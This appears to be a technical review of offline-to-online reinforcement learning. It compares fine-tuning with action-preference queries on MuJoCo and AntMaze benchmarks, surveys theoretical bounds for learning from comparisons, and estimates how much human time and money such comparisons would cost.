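O2TD3 beat OAP on all nine tasks, and O2SAC beat CQ2L on eight. Better starting points don't explain these results. O2TD3 started about 3 points above Yang and colleagues' TD3+BC agents, but it gained 18 points from fine-tuning, compared with 9.5 for OAP and 6 for Yang and colleagues' online baseline. O2SAC started about 3 points below Zhou and colleagues' version of CQL.

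However, the agent used somewhat more than 100,000 live steps, because that figure excludes the tests the program ran every 1,000 steps to find the best policy so far. Luo and colleagues also tried updating the reference policy on a fixed schedule, which needs no tests, and found the results competitive in most cases.

CQ2L's queries were answered by the value function of an agent trained with this same fine-tuning method. Two of the three CQ2L researchers had helped develop the method, but the team left it out of their comparison. A reader of that comparison would conclude that queries beat online fine-tuning on MuJoCo, when the best fine-tuning method the team had was 7 points ahead.

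The AntMaze results were closer at first. O2SAC averaged 67.9 after 200,000 steps, below CQ2L's 75.8. A third version, which starts from IQL and continues with PPO, averaged 76.0 after 200,000 to 250,000 steps.

Fine-tuning has since overtaken preference queries in the mazes. Several newer methods use a flow policy, a network that turns random noise into an action through a series of small adjustments. Such a policy can represent several different good actions in one state, such as going left or right around a wall. *Q-Flow* (2026) reports results for two of these methods, FQL and Q-Flow itself, on the six AntMaze tasks. After 200,000 live steps, FQL averaged 88.1 and Q-Flow 86.4. In the large mazes they scored between 78 and 84, compared with 65 and 73 for CQ2L. Before any live steps, they averaged 76.2 and 80.4, already slightly more than CQ2L achieved with its queries.

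Fine-tuning can reach higher scores. Every variant tested in *Flow Matching with Injected Noise for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scored between 90 and 100 in all six mazes. Choi and Xu's RankQ also finished well above CQ2L in the two large mazes after online training. Budgets differ between these studies, so the results are better evidence of how high fine-tuning can score than of how much it gains per step.

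Part of the gap reflects the offline algorithm rather than the kind of feedback. CQ2L builds on an algorithm from 2020 and OAP on one from 2021. Adding preference queries to a flow policy might also give much better results. The existing maze scores can't be used to separate the two causes. The MuJoCo comparison with O2TD3 and O2SAC largely separates them because each pair begins with the same offline algorithm.

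Live steps do not reliably help either. *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference* (2026) includes fine-tuning results for three tasks in a giant maze, each with a million live steps. ReBRAC, a policy constraint method, rose from scores between 2 and 52 to between 98 and 100, while IQL finished at 13 or below on all three. A result against one fine-tuning method is therefore weak evidence about fine-tuning in general, and a team that chooses its algorithm poorly could run a million live steps without any benefit.

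### Why acting may be hard to replace

Two recent studies trace the large benefit of interaction to the critic. Both find that a critic trained on fixed data is a poor starting point for further improvement.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only*, trained a HalfCheetah policy offline with Cal-QL to a score of 48. They then fine-tuned it several times, changing only the initial critic. One critic was Cal-QL's own, and the other three came from an agent trained entirely online, taken when its score was 12, 42 and 52. The policy improved faster and reached a higher final score with each of the online critics than with the offline one. This was true even of the critic taken at a score of 12, although performance dropped at first.

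Caution in offline training seems to be the cause. The offline critic had learned to rate unfamiliar actions low, and it still underrated them after 500,000 live steps. This suggests that offline pessimism can persist despite a large amount of contrary evidence. The persistent error is more informative than the online critics' advantage, which is unsurprising in itself because they had experience that the offline critic never received. The experiment covers only one robot.

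In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) tested whether offline training of the critic helps. On six simulated robot-arm tasks, they took a policy trained by imitation and fine-tuned it online, using a critic that had either been trained on the same recordings or started with random weights. Training the critic in advance brought little or no lasting benefit, and it slowed learning on several tasks.

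Dong and colleagues explain this by arguing that the two stages need different Q-values. A critic trained offline estimates an action's value if the original policy takes over afterwards, but fine-tuning requires its value if the improved policy takes over. They checked this by measuring preference accuracy, the share of states in which a critic rates a near-optimal agent's action above the original policy's. Even when the original policy succeeded almost every time, its critic ranked actions differently from the critics of agents trained online, though the difference was modest. They tried three ways of training the offline critic toward higher value, and none improved its rankings or the later fine-tuning. They conclude that the agent has to learn the critic it needs through interaction.

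More varied interaction helped further. Dong and colleagues trained several policies on the same recordings, ran each one, and used the combined results to start training the critic. This performed 26% better on average than using a critic trained on the recordings, but it required extra live data.

The two studies' results with random critics differed. Xiao and colleagues found that a critic with random weights quickly ruins a good policy, so their method holds the policy fixed while a new critic learns from some partly random live steps. Dong and colleagues' agents performed well with a random critic. Their training algorithm keeps the original policy and learns only small corrections to its actions, which probably limits the early damage from a bad critic.

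Neither study tested preference queries, but Dong and colleagues' measure, preference accuracy, gives some reason to think queries could help. It scores answers to action preference queries. The offline methods that failed to raise it learned only from the original recordings, whereas an oracle adds new information about which action is better. Queries might therefore correct a critic's rankings where more offline training did not.

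Even with correct rankings, the critic would still need much more training, because the answer to a preference query doesn't supply the reward and next state that a Bellman update needs. Neither the OAP paper nor the CQ2L paper directly tests whether agents trained with queries improve faster during online fine-tuning than agents trained without them.

Developers can now often avoid the initial drop in performance that is the usual practical objection to fine-tuning. De Lara and Shkurti's SMAC does this in the offline stage by training the critic so that its estimates rise toward actions common in the most successful recordings, which is close to what an ordinary online algorithm would produce. On all six of their tasks, agents trained this way improved without an initial drop when they continued with SAC or TD3. However, individual attempts can still end in accidents while the average score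 rises steadily, so SMAC does not justify live trials where even one serious mistake is unacceptable.

### The oracle's own training

OAP's oracles themselves came from online training. For the Gym and Adroit tasks, Yang and colleagues trained an SAC agent for 3 million live steps in each environment. SAC failed in the mazes, so they used IQL there, with 1 million training steps on recorded data followed by 1 million live steps.

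An SAC oracle used in OAP thus had 30 times as many live steps as the fine-tuned agent OAP was compared with. One oracle could serve several data sets for the same robot, which works out to 750,000 steps per Gym task. Altogether the oracles took 18 million live steps, while one fine-tuning run on each of the 20 tasks took 2 million in total.

On AntMaze, the experiment effectively compares TD3+BC fine-tuned for 100,000 live steps with IQL fine-tuned for a million, where the IQL agent passes on part of what it learned by answering OAP's queries. These IQL oracles averaged 69.7 across the six mazes, while the OAP agents they advised averaged 48.6. In the large mazes, the oracles scored only 47 and 34, and the OAP agents scored 0 and 9.4. Across all 20 tasks, OAP outscored its oracle once, on Walker2d with middling and expert recordings.

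Counting one query as equal to one live step also favours queries because an answer from the oracle carries more information. From a live step, the agent learns one reward and one next state, and only from its current state. The oracle's answer is a judgement about long-run value based on millions of such steps, and OAP can query the oracle about any recorded state. The oracle also needed the reward function throughout its training, so the experiments don't demonstrate the benefit of doing without one.

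Yang and colleagues answer that real expert models are "usually proprietary" and that outsiders can often query them only as black boxes. If such a model already exists, someone else has already trained it, so only the queries count. This reply is fair in some cases. For example, a manufacturer might have a good controller for its own machines and be willing to check a customer's actions without sharing the controller.

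Queries are the best option when the expert will compare actions but won't supply them. If the owner lets the customer see the expert's actions, the agent can imitate them directly, which gives it more information than a choice between two actions it already had. If the owner lets the expert control the machine, there may be no need for a second agent. If the expert learned in a simulator that the customer can also use, the customer can fine-tune there without risk. Queries also require an expert that shares the customer's goal and understands the same states and actions, as OAP's oracles did by design.

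The oracle doesn't have to be an expert for OAP to work. Yang and colleagues tried weaker oracles on two Hopper tasks, and even those with scores below 50 helped the agent more than live steps did. OAP had its largest leads over fine-tuning on these two Gym tasks, so the result may not carry over to the others.

### Would people's answers do as well?

Yang and colleagues' argument fits a person who can judge actions but not perform them better than it fits most expert models. People don't need live training steps in the agent's environment, and they often can't provide a controller to imitate. But in the experiments, value functions, not people, answered every query for both OAP and CQ2L.

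The queries in these experiments would also be very hard for people. The ant robot has eight joints to control and the Adroit hand has 24. The value function receives both actions as lists of numbers, along with the exact position and speed of every joint, and its output is always the same for the same inputs. A person would have to decide which of two lists of eight torques gets the ant to its goal sooner, and the difference after a single step might be too small to see. At ten seconds each, 100,000 choices would take about 280 hours. Showing people what happens over the next second or two could make the choice easier, but that would require a simulator or a live trial.

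## Is learning from comparisons harder in principle than learning from rewards?

Mathematical guarantees can isolate the effect of learning from comparisons instead of rewards, whereas the experiments with OAP and CQ2L change the algorithm along with the feedback. In the settings researchers have studied most, a learner that receives only comparisons improves at about the same rate as one that receives rewards. However, the constant factors in these guarantees can be very large, and most of the guarantees assume that the learner acts in its environment.

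### Two costs

The simplest setting is the contextual bandit, in which actions do not affect later contexts. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner sees a context $x_t$ (a state). A learner that uses comparisons then picks two actions, $a_t$ and $b_t$, and may ask an expert which is better.

Regret is the total value the learner loses by not choosing the best action every time. Let $f^*(x,a,b)$ be the true lead of action $a$ over action $b$, and $a^*_t$ the best action in round $t$. Then

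$$\text{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f^*(x_t,a^*_t,a_t)+f^*(x_t,a^*_t,b_t)\right]$$

If the best action is worth 0.9 and the learner picks actions worth 0.9 and 0.5, the round adds 0.4 to its regret. Regret that grows with $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds is a good result. Ignoring constants, it totals 1,000 after a million rounds, or 0.001 per round.

Query complexity is the number of comparisons the learner asks for. It is counted separately from the agent's actions because an agent can act millions of times, far more often than a person can answer questions.

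### Asking only when the answer could matter

AURORA, the algorithm that Sekhari and colleagues designed for this setting, starts with a class of candidate preference functions. Each one predicts how strongly the expert prefers any action to any other, and the class has to include the true one. Each round has four steps:

1. AURORA discards the functions that fit past answers badly.
2. It finds the best action under each remaining function.
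3. If they all agree on the best action, it takes that action and asks nothing.
4. If they disagree, it picks two actions from the candidates for best, asks the expert to compare them, and learns from the answer.

Because the answers are noisy, step 1 needs some tolerance. AURORA keeps a function $f$ as long as

$$\sum_{s<t} Z_s\,e_s(f)^2\le\beta$$

where $Z_s$ is 1 if it asked a question in round $s$ and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is the tolerance. The error $e_s(f)$ is the gap between two predictions of the lead in round $s$: the one that $f$ makes, and a running prediction fitted to the earlier answers.

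Suppose an agent can steer left, straight or right, always in the same context, and there are three candidate functions. The last column uses the Bradley-Terry model.

| Function | Left | Straight | Right | Best action | Chance that the expert prefers left to straight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First (true) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Left | 60% |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Straight | 40% |
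| Third | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Left | 69% |

Right is never the best action, so AURORA never tries it. It compares left with straight until the answers rule out the second function. Left is best under both remaining functions, so AURORA stops asking. The two functions still differ on whether straight is better than right, but that doesn't affect what the agent should do.

A simple majority vote would need about 67 comparisons to identify the better action with 95% confidence and would incur a total regret of about 27. Halving left's lead to 0.2 would quadruple the comparisons to about 270 but only double the regret to 54, because each wrong choice would add half as much regret.

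AURORA's bounds follow the same pattern:

$$\text{Regret}_T=\tilde O\left(\min\left\{\sqrt{AT\beta},\ \frac{A^2\beta^2 d}{\Delta}\right\}\right)$$

$$\text{Queries}_T=\tilde O\left(\min\left\{T,\ \frac{A^3\beta^3 d^2}{\Delta^2}\right\}\right)$$

Here $A$ is the number of actions, and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the best action and any other in any context. The eluder dimension $d$ measures how hard the class of functions is to learn. It is roughly the length of the longest sequence of questions in which each answer could still differ from the prediction of a learner that has fitted all the earlier answers. For linear functions, it grows with the number of features. The symbol $\tilde O$ omits constants and logarithmic factors.

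The first term in each bound covers the worst case, and the second covers problems with a clear best action. Worst-case regret also grows as $\sqrt T$ for learners that see rewards, and Sekhari and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid regret of order $\sqrt{AT}$ here. They also prove that an algorithm with that worst-case regret can't keep its questions rare when actions are nearly tied, because it must ask in a constant fraction of rounds on some problem where the best action's lead is $\Delta=\sqrt{A/T}$. For three actions and a million rounds, that lead is about 0.0017.

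These bounds are a poor guide to how many questions a person would have to answer. For a million rounds and a 5% chance of failure, $\beta$ is about 3,800 with Bradley-Terry answers. Each comparison of left with straight adds about 0.64 to the second function's error once the running prediction is accurate. AURORA would therefore need about 5,900 such comparisons to discard that function, almost 90 times as many as the majority vote needs.

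### Sequences of actions, and surpassing the expert

For tasks with $H$ steps, Sekhari and colleagues run a separate copy of AURORA for each step. The expert compares actions by its own expected future reward, so the lead of $a$ over $b$ is $Q^{\pi_e}(x,a)-Q^{\pi_e}(x,b)$, where $\pi_e$ is the expert's policy. Regret is now the expert's return minus the learner's, added up over $T$ episodes:

$$\text{Regret}_T\le\tilde O\left(H\min\left\{\sqrt{AT\beta},\ \frac{A^2\beta^2d}{\Delta}\right\}\right)-\text{Adv}_T$$

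The bound on queries is also $H$ times larger. The new term, $\text{Adv}_T$, adds up how much better the best available action is than the expert's own choice, over the states the learner visits:

$$\text{Adv}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a Q^{\pi_e}(x_{t,h},a)-V^{\pi_e}(x_{t,h})\right]$$

It is never negative. If it outgrows the first term, regret becomes negative, which means that the learner has done better than the expert.

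In the delivery robot's task with a shortcut, suppose the expert usually stops in state A for a reward of 2. In B, it turns left for 1 half the time and takes the shortcut for 5 the other half, an average of 3. Without discounting, continuing from A to B is worth 3 under the expert's policy, so the expert endorses continuing when asked. In B, it endorses the shortcut. A learner that follows both answers earns 5, which is 3 more than the expert's usual 2. One point of the gain comes from the choice in A and two come from the choice in B.

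In DAgger, an established imitation method, the expert gives the correct action in the states the learner visits. DAgger can't guarantee an improvement on the expert, because the expert demonstrates its usual move even when it would recognize a better one. The comparisons have a limit too. If the expert always turned left in B, going on from A would be worth 1, less than stopping, so the learner would settle on stopping in A even if it had learned on earlier visits to B to turn right there.

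AURORA's extension doesn't need rewards, but it has to act at every step, whether or not it asks a question. After the expert answers, it carries out one of its two proposed actions, chosen by a coin flip. Half the time, a robot next to a ledge would therefore make the turn the expert rejected. A developer could execute the preferred action instead, but the proof is for the version that uses the coin flip.

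### Turning comparisons into rewards

Another approach is to convert comparisons into rewards and leave the learning algorithm unchanged. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) place a program between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and a human judge. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The program keeps one fixed reference trajectory and a set of reward functions that fit the judge's answers so far.

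When the algorithm needs a reward for a new trajectory, the program checks whether the remaining reward functions roughly agree on the difference in reward between that trajectory and the reference. If they do, it returns that difference without asking the judge. Otherwise, it has the judge compare the two trajectories $m$ times and converts the new trajectory's share of wins into a difference in reward, using a curve such as the Bradley-Terry model's.

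With this program, the algorithm needs no more interaction than it would with true rewards. The number of comparisons is at most about

$$\tilde O\left(\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g(\epsilon)^2}\right)$$

where $d$ is the eluder dimension of the reward functions, $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the curve that converts a lead into a probability, and $g(\epsilon)$ is the largest reward error the algorithm tolerates while still finding a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best.

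The bound on comparisons doesn't grow with the amount of interaction, but it can still be larger than the bound on episodes. For small tasks with $S$ states and $A$ actions, Wang and colleagues give bounds of order $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ on episodes and $H^2S^2A^2/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$ on comparisons. With 100 states, four actions, ten steps and $\alpha$ at 0.2, the bound on comparisons is about 1,000 times the bound on episodes. The comparisons also have to be independent, but someone who sees the same pair 100 times will probably repeat their first answer.

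Researchers have since looked for more efficient ways to choose comparisons. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) select informative pairs in batches, so several people can answer at once. They prove a regret bound, and in their tests the method needed few comparisons to be competitive with learning from rewards.

Wang and colleagues' reduction does not apply directly to OAP's queries because its version for single actions assumes that the judge compares immediate rewards, whereas OAP's oracle compares long-run values.

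### What the judge's answers can't settle

Wang and colleagues' guarantee requires that some reward function in the learner's class explain the judge's preferences. The developer must also know the curve that converts one option's lead in reward into the probability that the judge prefers it, and the curve's slope must stay above zero.

In the first, judges prefer a good outcome to a middling one 70% of the time, the middling one to a bad one 80% of the time, and the good one to the bad one 90.3% of the time. The agent can take the middling outcome for certain or accept a gamble with a 61% chance of the good outcome and a 39% chance of the bad one. (The paper prints these two chances in reverse, and the example works only in this order.) Two different curves explain the answers equally well:

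| Assumed curve | Good | Middling | Bad | Value of the gamble | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 | −0.024 | Middling outcome |
| Piecewise linear | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.005 | Gamble |

More answers would not help, because both curves already predict the exact percentages. The Bradley-Terry curve is an assumption about people, so a learner that relies on it could make the wrong choice even with unlimited data.

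In the second example, the judge never makes a mistake, so the curve is flat except for a jump at zero. The judge always ranks the outcomes good, middling, bad. Values of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit every answer, and so do values of 1, 0 and −0.5. An even gamble between good and bad is worth −0.25 under the first set of values and 0.25 under the second.

Action preference queries avoid this problem if the judge can compare the gamble with the certain outcome directly, because the learner then needs only the judge's choice between them.

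### Lopsided comparisons

The slope condition can also make learning require a very large number of comparisons. The logistic curve flattens as one option pulls ahead, so the leading option is chosen more than 99.98% of the time whether its lead is 9 or 10. The smallest slope is 0.0066 if leads can reach 5 and 0.000045 if they can reach 10, which raises the factor $1/\alpha^2$ in Wang and colleagues' bound from about 23,000 to about 490 million. Longer trajectories allow larger leads, so the bound can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

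Some researchers conjectured that this exponential growth in data requirements was unavoidable. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) disproves the conjecture with an algorithm for which the data needed does not grow exponentially with the reward scale.

Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, go further for bandits. When rewards are linear in $d$ features (here $d$ is just the number of features), their algorithm, GINOP, has regret of at most

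$$\tilde O\left(d\sqrt{\frac{T}{1/4}}+\kappa d^3\right)$$

where 1/4 is the slope of the logistic curve at a tie, and $\kappa$ is one over its smallest slope. The first term, which dominates in the long run, doesn't contain $\kappa$ and grows at the same rate as with direct rewards. As GINOP improves, both of the actions it compares are close to the best, so it compares near-equals, where the curve is steepest and answers reveal the most about a difference. Wang and colleagues' program always compares with the same reference, and its answers become more lopsided as the agent improves. OAP has a similar weakness, since it always compares the agent's action with the recorded one.

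But reaching the long run may take many rounds. If rewards range from −5 to 5, $\kappa$ is about 22,000. With ten features, the second term of the bound then exceeds the first until about a trillion rounds. GINOP's actual regret may be far lower than the bound. In tests with 30 actions and 2,000 rounds, GINOP generally outperformed earlier algorithms whose bounds include $\kappa$ in the main term.

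### When no reward explains the preferences

All these results assume that people's answers reflect a consistent set of values, but people's preferences can be circular and can change. Wang and colleagues handle circular preferences by looking for a von Neumann winner, which is a policy (possibly randomized) that beats every other policy at least half the time. If judgments depend only on how each trajectory ends, two copies of a learning algorithm designed for rewards that change from episode to episode can find this policy by playing against each other.

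Comparisons have a higher cost when preferences change from one episode to the next. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, study a learner that picks two of $K$ options in every state it visits and learns only which one wins. They score each option by its chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. Even if the learner knows how its choices affect the next state, the lowest worst-case regret is of order

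$$(H^3SK)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

once $T$ is large enough. With changing numerical rewards, an algorithm that Wang and colleagues cite achieves regret of order $\sqrt T$. After a million episodes, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt T$ is 1,000. The two problems measure success differently, so the gap isn't purely a cost of comparisons. But the learner does have to keep choosing random pairs to estimate the scores, and many of those options are bad.

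Part of the difficulty comes from having to act on the pair being compared. In the hardest case that Tsuchiya and colleagues construct, every informative comparison moves the learner to a worse state for the rest of the episode. If the pair didn't affect the next state, the regret would be smaller by a factor of $H^{1/3}$, which is 10 for a task with 1,000 steps. OAP's queries avoid this difficulty because asking about an action doesn't change the agent's state.

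### Starting from demonstrations

None of the learners so far makes use of recorded data. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse one that starts with demonstrations and then learns from comparisons of trajectories online. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, first imitates the demonstrations. It then rules out every policy whose behaviour differs too much from the imitator's, and uses comparisons to choose among the rest. With $n$ demonstrations, the distance it allows shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, and its regret after $T$ rounds of comparison is at most

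$$\tilde O\left(\sqrt{T\log\left(1+\frac{T}{n}\right)}+\sqrt{\frac{T}{n\,\gamma_{\min}}}\right)$$

Here $\gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero probability that the expert reaches a particular state and action at a given step. If the expert reaches some situations only rarely, $\gamma_{\min}$ is small and the learner needs more demonstrations. The table gives the two terms for 1,000 rounds and a $\gamma_{\min}$ of 0.01. It leaves out constants and the size of the task, so only the trend is meaningful.

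| Demonstrations | First term | Second term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 68 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 26 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

For a fixed number of rounds, the bound approaches zero as demonstrations accumulate, but the proof assumes that the demonstrations come from the best policy. With enough of these demonstrations, imitation alone would be nearly optimal and the comparisons would add little. If the expert is flawed, BRIDGE may rule out the policies that improve on it, whereas AURORA's extension can surpass such an expert.

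Recorded data often include poor actions, and BRIDGE is sensitive to them. In a small grid world, Macuglia and colleagues replaced some of the expert's actions with random ones and measured the share of policies that remained after the first stage:

| Demonstrations | No random actions | 10% random | 20% random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 80 | 28.9% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
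| 1,000 | 8.0% | 65.6% | 95.4% |

At 20% noise, even 1,000 demonstrations ruled out fewer than 5% of the policies. The D4RL recordings from random or middling policies depart further from the theory's assumptions than these noisy demonstrations do.

BRIDGE had lower regret than both imitation alone and online comparisons alone in four simulated tasks. In the grid world, however, it chose from fewer than about 50 policies, while the comparison-only method had to search 1,000, including those same ones. The result confirms that a good shortlist speeds up the search, but it doesn't show that BRIDGE can train a better policy than those on the list.

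### A test in simulation

Yu tested directly whether an agent does worse when it learns from comparisons instead of numerical rewards. The agent runs eight trajectories from the same starting state. At each time step, the program compares every pair of trajectories still running by what happens from that step onward. An action gets credit according to how often its trajectory wins. The program determines the winners from the simulator's rewards, which the agent never sees.

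The fairest baseline is GRPO with credit at every time step, since it uses the same groups of trajectories but learns from their actual returns. The table also includes a version of Yu's method with a critic trained on comparisons, and PPO, a standard online algorithm that trains its critic on rewards. Scores are average final returns over ten runs.

| Task | Comparisons | Comparisons with critic | GRPO, actual returns | Reward model and PPO | PPO, true rewards |
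| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 1,481 | 2,196 | 1,622 | 2,371 | 4,488 |
| Hopper | 1,881 | 2,114 | 1,914 | 1,827 | 1,761 |
| LunarLander | 262 | 258 | 252 | 205 | 235 (longer training) |

Yu found no significant difference between comparisons and GRPO on these tasks or on a fourth, Acrobot. This agrees with the theory, but it is weaker evidence than showing that comparisons lose nothing. The LunarLander results were precise enough to establish that the two methods were equivalent to within 10% of GRPO's improvement over a random policy. On the other three tasks, the runs varied too much to establish this.

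On HalfCheetah, how finely the program assigned credit mattered much more than whether it learned from comparisons or actual returns. In a shorter experiment with five runs, an agent that credited every action with the result of the whole trajectory ended at −39 with comparisons and 2 with returns. With credit assigned at each time step, it ended at 1,094 with comparisons and 1,123 with returns.

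PPO scored 4,488 on HalfCheetah, about twice the 2,196 that comparisons reached with a critic. Access to numbers doesn't explain the gap by itself, because GRPO saw actual returns and still scored only 1,622. PPO can also use each reward to train its critic, which GRPO doesn't have. But the critic doesn't fully explain the gap either. Yu trained a reward model on the same comparisons and gave its rewards to PPO, much as Wang and colleagues' reduction would, and PPO reached only 2,371. The reward model predicted 99% of the comparisons correctly, so a reward function can apparently rank trajectories almost perfectly and still be much less useful for training than the true one.

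### Rewards or interaction?

Removing the need for rewards and removing the need for interaction are separate achievements:

| Method | Does learning need numerical rewards? | Must the agent act while learning? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AURORA and its extension | No | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues' reduction | No | Yes |
| BRIDGE | No | Yes, after imitation |
| Yu's method | No | Yes, with repeated starts from the same state |
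| OAP and CQ2L | Yes, recorded rewards | No |

Sim-OPRL comes closest to removing both, because it learns rewards from comparisons of trajectories simulated in a learned model.

The guarantees for AURORA's extension therefore don't apply to OAP. That learner queries the states its own policy reaches, so it can correct mistakes wherever they lead, whereas OAP queries only recorded states. One wrong action could take OAP's agent to a state that no query covered. For the same reason, the bound on an imitator's mistakes grows with $H^2$ when its labels cover only recorded states. Guarantees do exist for learning from a fixed set of preferences, but Wang and colleagues note that they assume the data already have good coverage.

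## What do comparisons cost when people make them?

At five seconds each, the 100,000 comparisons in OAP's budget would take a person about 139 hours. A robot that acts ten times a second finishes 100,000 live steps in under three hours, not counting resets, supervision and repairs. Comparisons therefore take more human time unless each one replaces many live steps, or the robot is slow or hard to reset. People have answered preference queries in several robotics studies, but they compared video clips instead of single actions and gave at most thousands of answers per task.

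### When is a comparison cheaper than a live step?

A query saves human time if it replaces more than this number of live steps:

$$\frac{c\,f}{k\,w}$$

Here $c$ is the number of seconds a person spends on a comparison, and $f$ is the number of steps the robot takes per second. $k$ is the total running time, including resets, per second of acting, and $w$ is the share of one person's attention that the robot needs.

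| Assumptions | Live steps one query must replace |
| --- | --- |
| 5 seconds per comparison, 10 steps a second, no resets, constant supervision | 50 |
| Same, but with two minutes of resetting for each minute of acting | 17 |
| Same as the first row, but 12 seconds per comparison | 120 |
| Same as the first row, but 50 steps a second | 250 |
| Same as the first row, but one person supervises ten robots | 500 |

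The simulated experiments give a rough idea of how many live steps one query can replace. On the MuJoCo tasks, the strongest fine-tuning methods did better with about 100,000 live steps than OAP or CQ2L did with a similar number of queries, so a query was worth about one step or less. But CQ2L with 90,000 queries beat CQL, a weaker fine-tuning method, with 250,000 steps, so each query was worth at least 2.8 CQL steps and possibly many more.

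Damage during live training can make it more expensive than comparisons. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the comparisons cost about $2,800 and three hours of live supervision cost about $60. Live training therefore costs more if the expected damage exceeds about $2,700, equivalent to a 27% chance of a $10,000 repair.

Comparisons also take less time than online feedback when the environment is slow. If a doctor adjusts a treatment every four hours, 100,000 live steps take about 46 years of patient care. Making 100,000 comparisons at two minutes each would take the doctor less than two years of full-time work.

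### How long people take

In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) timed 42 people as they compared videos of a robot arm moving cans from a table into bins. Each person judged 115 pairs, ten of which were repeats. Half saw two plain videos side by side and took 1,350 seconds in total on average, or about 12 seconds a pair. The other half used an interface that also marked key moments and unusual features of each trajectory. They took about 16 seconds a pair, but their answers were more consistent and they found the work less boring.

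These times don't include loading. The full sessions lasted 90 to 120 minutes because they also included instructions, a questionnaire and an interview. A company collecting labels could skip the interview, but it would still have to pay people for the time they spend on the instructions.

People also got faster with practice. In an earlier study by the same team, 12 people took an average of 15.4 minutes to compare 36 pairs, or about 26 seconds per pair. Answers should therefore take less time on average in long sessions, although Lyu and colleagues warn that people tire and their answers then get worse.

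Shorter clips take less time to compare. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) asked five students with no background in robotics to teach the simulated Hopper robot to do backflips. With 100 answers from a student, in batches of ten, an agent trained with their algorithm learned to do several backflips in a row. The labelling took about five minutes, but each student was answering for two algorithms at once, so each answer took about 3 seconds if the five minutes covers one algorithm, or 1.5 seconds if it covers both. Waiting for the agents to train and for new clips to appear brought the total to about 20 minutes.

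Leaving aside the smaller first study, people working at the speeds in these two studies would take between about 40 and 450 hours to give 100,000 answers. Neither study collected close to that many. Cheng and colleagues used between 500 and 80,000 labels per task in simulation, but 100 with real people.

The largest of the human efforts is *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), which collected comparisons from about 100 paid crowdworkers. They made 2,000 comparisons for each of 29 tasks, including D4RL robots, Atari games and simulated driving. The total, 58,000, is little more than half the number OAP uses for a single task. Each clip lasts two to four seconds, so watching a pair and answering takes at least about five seconds.

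Preparation also takes time. Yuan and colleagues wrote rules for each task, worked through five examples and checked some of the answers against their own. For the Atari games, they also asked workers to play for at least ten minutes first. If 20 workers shared the 2,000 comparisons for one game, they would spend a total of over three hours playing and, at five seconds an answer, just under three hours labelling.

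Yuan and colleagues used the 2,000 answers to train reward models, each of which then supplied all the rewards for offline training. On nine MuJoCo tasks, TD3+BC averaged 71.8 with the best of these models, close to the 76.5 it averaged with the true rewards. With a simpler reward model trained on the same answers, it averaged only 51.9. Part of each score comes from TD3+BC's imitation of the recorded actions, which doesn't depend on the rewards.

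Clips keep human effort low because a pair of four-second clips covers 400 recorded steps, whereas an action preference query covers one. But the answers about clips replace a missing reward function, while OAP already has the rewards and needs information about actions that the recordings don't contain.

### What a person would have to see

Four-second clips of the MuJoCo robots contain 200 steps, so each action lasts one fiftieth of a second. People couldn't judge that action from a still picture, because it doesn't show how fast each joint is moving. A list of joint torques would not help most people either. Four of the 12 people in the first *FARPLS* study said they would ignore some specialist measures of arm movement because they found them hard to interpret or unimportant. One of them cared more about whether the object was safe and whether the robot finished in reasonable time.

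A workable query would therefore have to show what each action leads to, for example by simulating a few seconds of a stated policy after it. But the policy may correct for the difference between the actions within a step or two, so that the clips look the same. Holding each action for half a second would make the difference visible, but the person would then be judging 25 steps of the same torque instead of the single action that the Q-value describes. A developer with an accurate simulator can also usually train the agent in it, so queries would mainly be useful if nobody could write down the reward.

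Clips from existing recordings avoid both problems, which is probably why most human studies use them. But Lyu and colleagues point out that video can't show contact force or power use, which participants said they would take into account if they had the information. Yuan and colleagues told their workers that the walking robot should go as far as possible while using the least energy. Their detailed rules mention only posture, gait and distance, so the answers probably contain little information about energy use.

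Single actions are easier to judge when they are decisions that people already make, such as changing lanes or raising a dose. But the closest examples use longer stretches of behaviour. The crowd workers compared driving clips of about three seconds, or 50 steps. Pace and colleagues suggest asking clinicians which courses of treatment lead to good outcomes, but they tested their method on simulated sepsis patients and report no trial with clinicians.

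### Asking about simulated trajectories

Sim-OPRL, the method that Pace and colleagues tested on sepsis, reduces the number of questions by choosing which simulated trajectories to ask about. In each round, it trains several reward models on the answers so far. For each reward model, it finds the policy that does best in simulation, with a penalty for entering situations where its models of the environment make different predictions. It then runs these policies in simulation and asks about the two trajectories whose ranking differs most across the reward models.

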